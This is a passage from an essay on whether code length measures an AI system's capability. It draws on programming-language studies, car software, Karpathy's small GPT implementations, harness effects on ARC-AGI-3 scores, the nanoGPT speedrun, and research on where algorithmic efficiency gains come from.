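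Line counts tracked working time reasonably well. The median programmer took 10.0 hours in C, C++ or Java and 3.1 hours in a scripting language, where programs were shorter. The median rate was between 22 and 31 lines an hour in every language except Python. But the relationship was weaker for individual programmers. The correlation between length and working time, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.76 for C and C++, 0.59 for the scripting languages and 0.5 for Java. Differences in length accounted for between a quarter and three-fifths of the variation in working time.

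In Prechelt's comparison, students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs under supervision, whereas volunteers from the internet wrote the scripts, reported their own hours and had better test data. Prechelt therefore advises readers to trust only the large differences. A factor of two or three in length is probably large enough to trust, particularly since it has a simple explanation.

His results agree with a common assumption in planning software projects, that a line of code takes about as much effort in one language as in another. Barry Boehm found the same, so his cost model, CoCoMo, predicts a project's effort from its lines of code without adjusting for the level of the language. A different method counts function points, units of what a program does for its users. The software analyst Capers Jones estimated that one function point takes 91 lines in C, 53 in Java and 21 in Perl. By his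 figures, the functions in 100 million lines of C would take only about 23 million lines of Perl. Perl is too slow and unpredictable to control a car's brakes, but the comparison shows how much the line count for the same functions can depend on the language.

A famous exchange from 1986 is more extreme. The columnist Jon Bentley asked Donald Knuth, one of the most admired computer scientists alive, to demonstrate a style of programming in which the program reads like an essay. Knuth's task was to print the most common words in a text, with the number of times each occurred. His program appeared in Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy, in *A Literate Program*, together with a review by Doug McIlroy. McIlroy admired the program and then did the same job with six commands of the operating system Unix, each of which passes its output to the next:

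1. `tr -cs A-Za-z '\n'` puts every word on its own line.
2. `tr A-Z a-z` changes capitals to small letters.
3. `sort` brings identical words together.
4. `uniq -c` merges identical words and counts them.
5. `sort -rn` moves the highest counts to the top.
6. `sed ${1}q` prints as many lines as the user asked for and stops.

*More shell, less egg* describes Knuth's version as more than ten pages of Pascal, while Spinellis, in *Was Knuth Really Framed by Jon Bentley?*, describes it as eight. McIlroy's version is tiny by comparison. Knuth had set out to show a style of explanation, not to write the shortest program, so the difference doesn't mean he wrote far too much code. McIlroy later said that the contest wasn't a setup and that he wrote his critique after proofreading the column.

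There are better objections to the comparison. svat, a commenter on a programming forum, points out that somebody had to write `sort` and the other commands, that Knuth and most of the column's readers didn't have Unix, and that Knuth's program ran more efficiently. Spinellis discusses another objection, that the task happened to suit Unix tools. A slightly different task, such as finding the most common pairs of words and measuring how much the two words differ in spelling, might have been much harder to do with them. These objections make the six commands less impressive as programming but a better example of the problem with line counts. McIlroy's program is short because the commands it calls already existed and suited this particular task.

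Engineers also compare the quality of programs, usually by faults or warnings per thousand lines, on the reasonable assumption that more code gives more places for mistakes. NASA ran a checking tool, Coverity, on the Camry's engine software and got 418 warnings, which is 1.41 per thousand lines without comments and blank lines, or 0.74 with them. NASA treats anything near or below one as a sign of a well-managed project, so the Camry does noticeably better if comments and blank lines are counted. NASA also cites Coverity's published rate of 0.219 for GCC, a widely used compiler of 851,149 lines. GCC was about 50% longer than Toyota's program but had fewer than half as many warnings. Size alone clearly doesn't determine how many problems a program has, although a warning isn't a confirmed fault and different tools flag different things.

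Using line counts to estimate effort assumes that people write the lines. Code generators had already made this less true of cars, and language models now make it much less true, because they can write code far faster than any programmer. Code size was never very good evidence of capability, and a large recent codebase is also weaker evidence of years of human work than one of the same size from 2009.

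### Testing the argument from cars

The figure of 100 million lines in the argument's first premise is weakly sourced. But even if the true figure were 10 million, the argument would still imply that general intelligence needs over 10 million lines, a thousand times Chollet's estimate.

The second premise, that a mind does more than a car's software, is mostly true if "more" means a wider range of tasks. No person could time sparks to a fraction of a millisecond or check dozens of sensors continuously, but people can do many more kinds of things, and engineers can learn to design systems that do these. The premium car of 2009 had perhaps 100 million lines of code and couldn't drive itself through town, whereas its owner could after some dozens of hours of practice. Almost none of those lines were for driving, the skill here that most resembles general intelligence.

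The argument fails at its third premise, that software that does more needs more code. Prechelt's programs did the same thing at very different lengths, and so did Knuth's and McIlroy's. Toyota's program could have lost its near-copies and worked as before. There is a weaker version of the premise that does hold, which is that when people specify each behaviour by hand, more behaviours take more code. If a car has *n* functions and function *i* takes $\ell_i$ lines, then

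$$L_{\text{hand}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i.$$

For a system that learns, the sum changes. Let $\ell_0$ be the length of the learner, and let *E* be the set of functions that people still have to write by hand because the system can't learn them, or can't learn them safely. Then

$$L_{\text{learner}} = \ell_0 + \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i.$$

The second sum includes only the exceptions, so the total no longer grows with everything the system can do. A defender of the argument from cars therefore needs to show that either the learner or the list of exceptions is long, rather than point to how much a mind does. The claim about exceptions deserves to be taken seriously, because at the 40,000 lines per function that the popular figure implies, 25 exceptions would take a million lines, a hundred times Chollet's limit for the whole program.

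Car software suggests some of what would be on the list. Much of it is there to run separate devices, and a robot would also need code for its own motors and sensors. A program that works through text on an ordinary computer would need very little code of this kind, since the operating system already handles the screen and the disk. Code for variants would hardly be needed. Cars have it because a carmaker sells one model with 80 optional extras, but a developer who wants only one working system can choose a single set of hardware.

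The need for fault-handling code is more likely to carry over to a learning system. A learner might well learn what to do when something in the outside world breaks, as people do, but it would have difficulty learning to recover from corruption of its own memory. Toyota's software kept a second copy of some critical values, with every bit inverted, so that it could detect damage to either copy, and someone had to write that code by hand. Rare and dangerous events are also hard to learn from directly. According to Charette's article, airbag software has 15 to 40 milliseconds to decide which bags to fire and in what order. A manufacturer can't let each car learn this from its own crashes, although it could train a system in advance on data from crash tests.

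A research program that nobody sells can ignore most of the legal requirements that apply to products, but a company that sold a generally intelligent system would probably need code, possibly a lot of it, for records, access controls and safety checks. Chollet's estimate doesn't appear to include this code, so it could be right about the program that learns and still be far too low for the product.

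Macfarlane reports a forecast that a self-driving car would need a billion lines of code, ten times as many as the high-end car of 2012. The forecast is an example of the industry itself relying on the third premise, since it assumes that driving is another large set of functions for people to write. Tesla has since replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a trained network, which tests the premise more directly than any comparison between a car and a mind.

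## Line counts of AI systems and what they leave out

When a system learns, people have to write the learner and whatever exceptions it can't learn. Several complete learners for language models are public, so anyone can measure their length. The shortest well-known example is microgpt, which Karpathy released in February 2026. It trains a tiny GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a list of first names and then makes up new ones. In *microgpt*, Karpathy describes the program as 200 lines of Python with no dependencies and writes that he can't simplify it further.

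"No dependencies" here means no added libraries, though the program does use modules that come with Python for things like logarithms and random numbers.

### microgpt, part by part

About 154 of the lines in Karpathy's file are code. The rest are comments and blank lines.

| Part | Lines of code | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 4 | Loads Python's own modules and fixes the random numbers |
| Data | 7 | Downloads and shuffles the names |
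| Tokenizer | 4 | Turns letters into numbers |
| Automatic differentiation | 38 | Works out how each weight affects the error |
| Weights | 16 | Creates them with random values |
| Transformer | 44 | Predicts the next letter |
| Optimiser | 11 | Adjusts the weights |
| Training loop | 16 | Repeats all this 1,000 times |
| Sampling | 14 | Makes up new names |

The data are 32,033 names, such as "emma" and "olivia". The tokenizer gives each of the 26 letters a number and adds a 27th symbol to mark where a name starts or ends. The program then creates 4,192 weights, arranged in nine tables:

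$$\underbrace{27 \times 16}_{\text{symbols in}} + \underbrace{16 \times 16}_{\text{positions}} + \underbrace{4 \times 16 \times 16}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{2 \times 64 \times 16}_{\text{two-layer network}} + \underbrace{27 \times 16}_{\text{scores out}} = 4{,}192.$$

The transformer starts by looking up 16 numbers for the current symbol and 16 for its position in the name, and adds the two sets together. The next step, attention, is the only place where information from earlier letters comes in. From the numbers at each position, the program computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query at position *t* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of their values:

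$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Here *d* is the length of the query, which is 4 because microgpt runs four small attention calculations side by side. The result goes through a two-layer network, and the last table turns the output into a probability for each of the 27 symbols.

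Training compares these probabilities with the symbol that comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct symbol. Random guessing among 27 symbols gives a loss of log 27, or about 3.3. To reduce the loss, the program must calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. It records the inputs to each calculation and how sensitive the result is to each input. Then it works backwards from the loss, multiplying the sensitivities along each path and adding the products. Karpathy's example is *L* = *ab* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Since *a* affects *L* through both terms, its total effect is *b* + 1 = 4, and raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by about 0.004.

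The optimiser, a standard method named Adam, uses these sensitivities (gradients) to adjust the weights. For each weight θ it keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. After correcting both for having started at zero, it updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where η is the step size, which shrinks to almost nothing by the end of the run, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the sampling code picks a first letter at random according to the model's probabilities, feeds it back in to get the second, and continues until the end marker comes up. Karpathy's run produced "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", along with a few real names such as "anna".

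The loss falls to about 2.37, which means that the model typically gives the correct symbol a probability of about 9%, up from 4%. This is only slightly better than the loss of about 2.45 that Karpathy got on the same names in an earlier course, using a table that counts which letter follows which. The run takes about a minute on his MacBook and uses only 1,000 of the 32,033 names, once each. A longer run or a larger model would do better, and Karpathy points out that either requires changing only a few numbers in the file.

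Karpathy's 200 lines aren't a strict minimum either. A user called Chrisbryan17, commenting on the code, posted a variant that he puts at 117 lines. But Karpathy wrote his version at the end of what he calls a decade-long obsession with simplifying language models, and it shortens the transformer and Adam, which other people had invented. As with Turing's child program, the line count doesn't include the work of finding out what to write.

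### Longer programs and what they can do

OpenAI's public model file for GPT-2 defines the transformer in a little under 200 lines but doesn't train it. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) does the same calculation in 60 lines, using a Python library for array arithmetic and OpenAI's trained weights. Karpathy's nanoGPT adds training, with roughly 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop, according to *nanoGPT*, a commentary on the project. He wrote the training code for llm.c in C, without Python or PyTorch. Karpathy, in *llm.c*, says the version for an ordinary processor has about 1,000 lines, and the file, *train_gpt2.c*, has 1,175. The longest of these programs is nanochat, with 8,304 lines according to Karpathy (2025), *nanochat*.

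| Program | Lines | What it can do | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's model file | under 200 | Continues a text, once it has trained weights | TensorFlow, a library like PyTorch |
| *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* | 60 | The same | NumPy, OpenAI's weights |
| microgpt | 200 | Trains a model that makes up names | Python |
| nanoGPT | about 600 | Trains the smallest GPT-2 in about four days on eight GPUs | PyTorch |
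| llm.c, ordinary processor | 1,175 | Trains the same model, very slowly | A C compiler |
| llm.c, early GPU version | about 2,000 | Trains it at about PyTorch's speed | Nvidia's GPU software |
| nanochat, 2025 | 8,304 | Trains a weak chatbot for about $100 and serves it on a web page | PyTorch and many smaller packages |

With OpenAI's weights, the 60-line program can write English, which microgpt can't do. The longer programs mostly handle more of the steps themselves or run faster.

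nanochat's own results show how much can change while the code stays nearly the same. The $100 model scored 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, and Karpathy compares talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. A larger model, with 1.9 billion weights and about $800 of training, outperforms GPT-2 but in his words "falls dramatically short" of GPT-5. To get from the $100 model to one of GPT-2's standard, a user edits three commands. In a later version, which Karpathy describes as having a single dial, the user chooses the number of layers and the program works out the other settings.

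Karpathy also keeps a table of how long nanochat takes to match GPT-2 on a machine with eight H100 chips. The time fell from 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026 to 2.02 hours on 4 March. Most of the improvement came in the last step, from 2.76 hours, when he and another contributor switched to a different set of training texts. OpenAI's original run took 168 hours and cost about $43,000, compared with $48 for the two-hour run, although much of that difference comes from better chips.

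### Is everything else "just efficiency"?

A comment at the top of microgpt claims that the file is the complete algorithm and that everything else "is just efficiency". To see how much efficiency that leaves out, we can estimate how fast microgpt calculates. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each symbol, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. About 3,500 of microgpt's weights are used in multiplications, and 1,000 names contain about 7,000 symbols to predict. The run therefore takes

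$$6 \times 3{,}500 \times 7{,}000 \approx 1.5 \times 10^8 \text{ operations}$$

in about a minute, or 2.5 million a second. Suppose a faster computer manages 10⁷.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10⁷ operations a second, that comes to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^7} = 5 \times 10^{19} \text{ seconds} \approx 1.6 \text{ trillion years},$$

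more than a hundred times the age of the universe. The estimate of Grok 4's compute is uncertain, since companies rarely publish such numbers. Epoch AI labels several of its estimates for other models "low-precision" or "speculative", and inferred at least two of them from benchmark scores. But if the figure for Grok 4 were ten times too high, the run would still take 160 billion years.

The real run was feasible because it used a very large number of faster chips and code that makes good use of them. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $490 million, assuming a rental price of around $2 an hour for an H100. This implies about 240 million chip-hours, which would take one chip 27,000 years, or 100,000 chips about 100 days. On these rough numbers, moving from plain Python to well-programmed GPUs makes the run about 60 million times faster, and spreading the work over many GPUs makes it another 100,000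 times faster.

Some of the speed-up doesn't need special hardware. On a MacBook Pro, Karpathy's llm.c takes about 1.3 seconds to process 256 symbols with a model of 124 million weights. That is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, some 60,000 times microgpt's rate, from a program six times as long. The comparison somewhat overstates C's advantage, because larger models keep a processor busier. For microgpt's tiny model, the user chanjoongx reports under Karpathy's code that a NumPy version runs about 250 times faster. His GPU was slower than NumPy because the calculations were too small to be worth sending to it.

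Karpathy's remark is nearly right about the mathematics of a GPT. PyTorch applies the same chain rule to whole arrays that microgpt applies to single numbers. But nobody could train a frontier model just by changing microgpt's settings, even with unlimited time. Its backward pass uses one nested function call for each link in a chain of additions, and Python by default stops a program at about 1,000 nested calls. Modern models are more than 10,000 numbers wide, so a single sum would exceed the limit. One extra line of code would raise the limit, but memory is a harder problem because microgpt keeps a separate Python object for every intermediate result.

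The remark also applies only to GPTs. If general intelligence needs something that GPTs lack, such as the ability to keep learning after training, a faster microgpt won't have it either.

### What engineers add for scale

GPU kernels are small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on thousands of values at once. A good kernel also avoids moving data unnecessarily. For example, FlashAttention combines several steps of the attention calculation into one so that the GPU doesn't have to write out the intermediate results and read them back. Kernels add a lot of code. llm.c took about 1,000 lines on an ordinary processor and 2,000 on a GPU, and had grown to about 3,000 by the time it was slightly faster than PyTorch.

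Distributed training splits the work between chips. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes different text. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update. If the model is too large for one GPU, engineers also have to divide the model and write code to pass intermediate results between the parts at the right time. They need code that regularly saves the weights too, because some chips will fail in a run that uses thousands, and without a saved copy the run would have to start again. To save time and memory, they store numbers with fewer digits. This can make training unstable, so they need more code to keep it stable.

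All of that fits Karpathy's description, but data processing fits it less well. microgpt's dataset is a list with one name per line, whereas a large language model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. Developers remove duplicates, filter out poor text and choose how much of each kind to include. These choices affect what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. In principle, someone could supply the finished text without the code that produced it, much as Karpathy's file downloads a list that was already clean.

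Post-training is the clearest exception. The first stage of training produces a model that continues documents, and developers then have to turn it into an assistant. They first train it further on example conversations, which requires new data but no new algorithm. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the training code makes high-scoring answers more likely. microgpt has no code for scoring answers or learning from the scores. Making it faster would not add that code, although a basic version is short.

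nanochat does include it. In Karpathy's $100 run, reinforcement learning on school maths problems raised the share the model solved from 4.6% to 7.6%. That is a large relative gain from a very low base, and it suggests that a small model doesn't become good at maths just because the code for the extra stage is there.

The leading companies don't publish how many lines of code they use for all this. Their training code is probably much longer than nanochat, since it has to run on far larger machines and many engineers add to it. The public examples show that the core of a language model is short, but they give little idea of how long the code for a frontier model is.

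### The software underneath

nanochat's file of dependencies, which lists the packages it needs with their exact versions, is 2,004 lines long. This is about a quarter of the length of nanochat's own code, and it only names the packages.

Karpathy gives the size of PyTorch as 245 MB and the standard Python interpreter as 107 MB. Together they are about 7,000 times the size of llm.c's 49.5 KB file for ordinary processors. Both figures are for installed packages, largely in compiled form, so the earlier conversion of 35 bytes per line doesn't apply to them. PyTorch's public source code runs to well over a million lines. Much of that length comes from supporting many kinds of network and hardware, while llm.c began with a single model.

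PyTorch relies on Nvidia's libraries. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, cuDNN provides neural network operations, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. Nvidia doesn't publish the source code of cuBLAS or cuDNN, so outsiders can't count their lines. PyTorch also depends on drivers, an operating system, and the compilers that built everything else. The compiler GCC alone is longer than the Camry's engine software.

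llm.c avoids PyTorch and Python when it trains, but its fast version doesn't avoid Nvidia's libraries. Karpathy explains that he wants the main code to stay readable, and might reject a change that made it 2% faster at the cost of 500 complicated lines. Calling cuBLAS, on the other hand, is an easy choice for him, because it makes the program much faster and takes one line. That line adds an unknown amount of Nvidia's code to what the program needs, and a count of llm.c goes up by one.

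### Glue code and harnesses

A finished product also has code around the model. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. At that ratio, 10,000 lines of machine-learning code would come with at least 190,000 lines of glue code.

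The 5% figure is a warning from experienced engineers, not a measurement from a sample of systems. It also dates from before large language models, when companies often trained a separate model for each product. A single model that handles many tasks might need less glue code per task. Sculley and colleagues didn't regard all the glue code as unavoidable. Part of their argument was that a company could save money by rewriting the learning code to suit its own system instead of wrapping a generic package.

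Even nanochat, which Karpathy keeps as small as he can, contains a lot of code besides the learner. In the 2026 version, one file defines the transformer and another defines the optimiser. Dozens of others download data, build the tokenizer, test the model on exams, save its weights, write reports, run Python code that the model produces, and display the chat page.

An agent needs a harness too, and the basic loop is simple:

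1. Send the conversation so far, with a list of available tools, to the model.
2. If the reply asks for a tool, run it and add the result to the conversation.
3. Repeat until the reply doesn't ask for one.

A programmer can write a basic harness in under a hundred lines, but the harnesses people use every day are much longer. By popular estimates, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant controlled through messaging apps, each have several hundred thousand lines. The extra code handles things like permissions, menus, conversations too long for the model's input, and connections to other services. Changing the harness can also change the same model's test score.

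NanoClaw is a deliberately small alternative to OpenClaw. One writer puts it at about 500 lines and another at about 4,000. Comments and blank lines don't usually explain an eightfold difference, so the two writers probably counted different versions, or one of them counted only the central files. Both counts also leave out Anthropic's Agent SDK, a large package that NanoClaw runs on and that provides the machinery of Claude Code, including the loop above. NanoClaw's own code mostly connects the SDK to messaging apps and isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

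### Which layers are necessary

Some of these layers are necessary for any system of this kind, while others are there because computers are slow and engineers' time is expensive.

| Layer | Necessary in principle? | Necessary in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, gradients and optimiser | Yes, or some other way of learning | Yes |
| Interpreter or compiler | No, since people can write machine code directly | Yes |
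| Operating system | No, a program can run on bare hardware | Yes |
| PyTorch | No, as llm.c shows | No, but it saves a great deal of work |
| GPU kernels and distributed training | No, given unlimited time and memory | Yes, for a large model |
| Data-processing code | No, if somebody supplies suitable data | Yes |
| Post-training code | Only for behaviour that the first stage doesn't produce | Yes, for a useful assistant |
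| Harness | Only a way to get input in and output out | Yes, for an agent that uses tools |

The code strictly required for a GPT, shown in the first column, fits into a few hundred lines. Adding a simple form of reinforcement learning and a basic harness would still leave the total far below Chollet's 10,000 lines, which supports the case for a short program. The second column supports Menezes's objection about dependencies, since nobody trains a large model without millions of lines of other people's software.

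Carmack's estimate covers only new code, so he can accept both columns. The estimate could still be too low if the existing software layers didn't suit a new kind of learner. PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. Chollet's search for symbolic programs may need different operations, so his engineers might have to write more of their own fast code than engineers building another GPT.

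## Experiments and rewrites that separate code size from capability

Researchers can find out how much the code contributes to a system's capability by changing the code, weights, data or compute while holding the other three fixed.

### The same code at different sizes

OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind with its 2020 language model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The engineers changed a short list of settings between sizes. The smallest model has 12 layers, each 768 numbers wide, and the largest has 96 layers, each 12,288 wide. Assuming six operations per weight per token, training compute rises from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 1,400.

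One test was two-digit arithmetic, with questions such as "What is 98 plus 45?" The prompt included solved examples, but the model's weights didn't change during the test.

| Weights | Two-digit addition, % correct | Two-digit multiplication, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 4.3 |
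| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 29.2 |

OpenAI did not add an arithmetic routine to the larger models. It did have to add code to split them across many GPUs, but that code only made the run possible.

The leap between 6.7 and 13 billion weights comes partly from the scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as a failure. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) instead measured the loss on the correct answer for models of the GPT-3 family and found that it improved smoothly with size. The study also asked the models to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models didn't seem to understand the question, larger ones mostly answered George Washington to both, and only still larger ones got both right.

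GPT-3's arithmetic was also much less general than a pocket calculator's. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that it did poorly on large numbers, and that language models' arithmetic scores correlate strongly with how often the numbers in the question occur in ordinary text. A programmer can write an exact adder in a few lines. GPT-3 acquired arithmetic through scale, without anyone coding it, but was less reliable than such an adder.

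Newer families of models follow the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 include six of the same basic design, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Alibaba reports that, before any post-training, the smallest scored about 53% on the MMLU exam and the largest about 84%, with each model scoring higher than the next smaller one. The last step, from 14 to 32 billion weights, added less than three points. Adding weights can stop helping on a particular test, either because there is little room left to improve or because the models need something else.

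### The same weights in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The harness made a large difference at every level of the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

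| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between turns. In each turn of a game, the model receives a description of the board and chooses an action. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, a step called compaction condenses it so the model can keep using its earlier work.

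TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that, on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model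 produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra make the claim credible.

A developer needs very little code to keep the reasoning. The harness sends the last response's identifier with the next request, and OpenAI's servers handle the reasoning from there. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the lines of code on those servers, so a line count of the harness would leave out most of the change, much as a line count of llm.c leaves out Nvidia's library.

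ARC Prize uses Standard scores to compare models because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, and another company's features might be better or worse. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. TNW admits that its launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

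There is also a reasonable case for the higher figure. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they don't normally face. Which score to use depends on whether the goal is to compare models or measure what the whole product can do.

ARC Prize's two harnesses supply memory, while the skill at the games comes from the model's weights. Custom harnesses are harder to judge. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The company benefits from a high score, and outsiders would need to check the harness code for anything specific to the games before crediting the model with the result.

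In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game. Some longer runs produced a small software library. These programs raise the same counting problem as Chollet's knowledge base.

### The same target with different training code

Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Under the rules in Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, a contestant has one machine with eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%, out of some 50,000 possible tokens. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached the same loss in 45 minutes.

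*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds some months later. By May 2026, djdumpling (2026) had cut it to 81.2 seconds in *modded nanoGPT WR*, 33 times as fast as the first run. Wang (2026) reports a claim of 77.34 seconds in June.

One of the first improvements made the program shorter. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a directory's copy of the project's early notes, Jordan's 446-line version reached the same loss as Karpathy's 858-line version after training on half as much text. Some of the deleted lines probably did things the contest didn't need. The script has since grown again, partly because contestants added specialised GPU code.

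Many of the most useful changes are tiny. Squaring the output of a simple function inside the network takes one expression. A bigger one is Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and others developed to replace Adam for most of the weights. For each table of weights, Muon keeps a running total *M* of recent gradients, which usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Muon evens this out. It scales *M* down to get a starting table *X*, then repeats

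$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\mathsf T})X + c\,(XX^{\mathsf T})^2X$$

five times, with three fixed constants, and uses the result to update the weights. The whole optimiser fits in a few dozen lines, and Jordan's log credits it with cutting the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A later record, 12.0 minutes instead of 13.1, came from installing a newer version of PyTorch. In that case the improvement was entirely in a dependency.

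Gains are now much smaller and take a lot of searching. djdumpling and two classmates tried dozens of ideas that failed before they found one that saved 0.6 seconds. It gives each attention head a learned number that controls the strength of one operation, which let them train for 30 fewer steps. AI agents also do this kind of work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counts four records credited to AI agents by April 2026. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents in a related contest, where contestants mainly adjust the optimiser and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours (more than a year and a half on a single chip), and lowered the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930.

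The contest doesn't measure general capability, because the model has only 124 million weights and contestants can tune everything to one dataset, one machine and one target. Some of the gains still apply outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements in nanochat, which trains a larger model, originated in the speedrun.

### Where the largest efficiency gains came from

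By an earlier estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They ran ablations, removing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

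Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method uses compute *C* and a new one reaches the same result with *C′*, the gain is

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'}.$$

Most single components improved efficiency less than twofold, and their gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate estimates predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older type of network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding published estimates for things the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of nearly 300.

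Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. The older network was an LSTM, which reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. For both types, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute, $C^{-\alpha}$, but α is larger for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives

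$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}/\alpha_{\text{transformer}}},$$

so the transformer's advantage keeps growing as compute increases. In the experiments it was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 352-fold at the compute levels of 2023, even for a transformer with old-fashioned components.

A further 3.7-fold gain came from changing two settings, the number of weights and the amount of training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Fixing this takes no new code.

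Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold when they include the smaller improvements. The move from LSTMs to transformers makes up 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The transformer in microgpt takes 44 lines, and a programmer could write a basic LSTM in about as many, so the most important change in a decade replaced a few dozen lines with a few dozen others. This is strong evidence against using length to measure an algorithm's value. The code itself still matters, because no amount of tuning an LSTM's settings would have turned it into a transformer.

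I trust the direction of the result more than the 352-fold figure, which is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million weights and is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Few people have worked out how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and anything after 2023.

The ablations showed gains of less than a factor of ten at small scale, while the speedrun achieved a factor of 33 from an even newer starting point. The two figures measure different things. A speedrun entry can win by keeping the chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of calculations, and it can use methods that appeared after 2023.

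*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that this may be because researchers expected to have a lot of compute and so found algorithms that use it well. If so, progress at small scales was slow because researchers were looking elsewhere, and much better algorithms for small machines could still exist. Chollet's approach depends on something like this being true.

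### Google Translate's 500 lines

Companies have also replaced large amounts of existing code with trained networks. The most famous example is Google Translate, where 500 lines reportedly replaced 500,000. People usually credit this figure to Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, without saying how the lines were counted.

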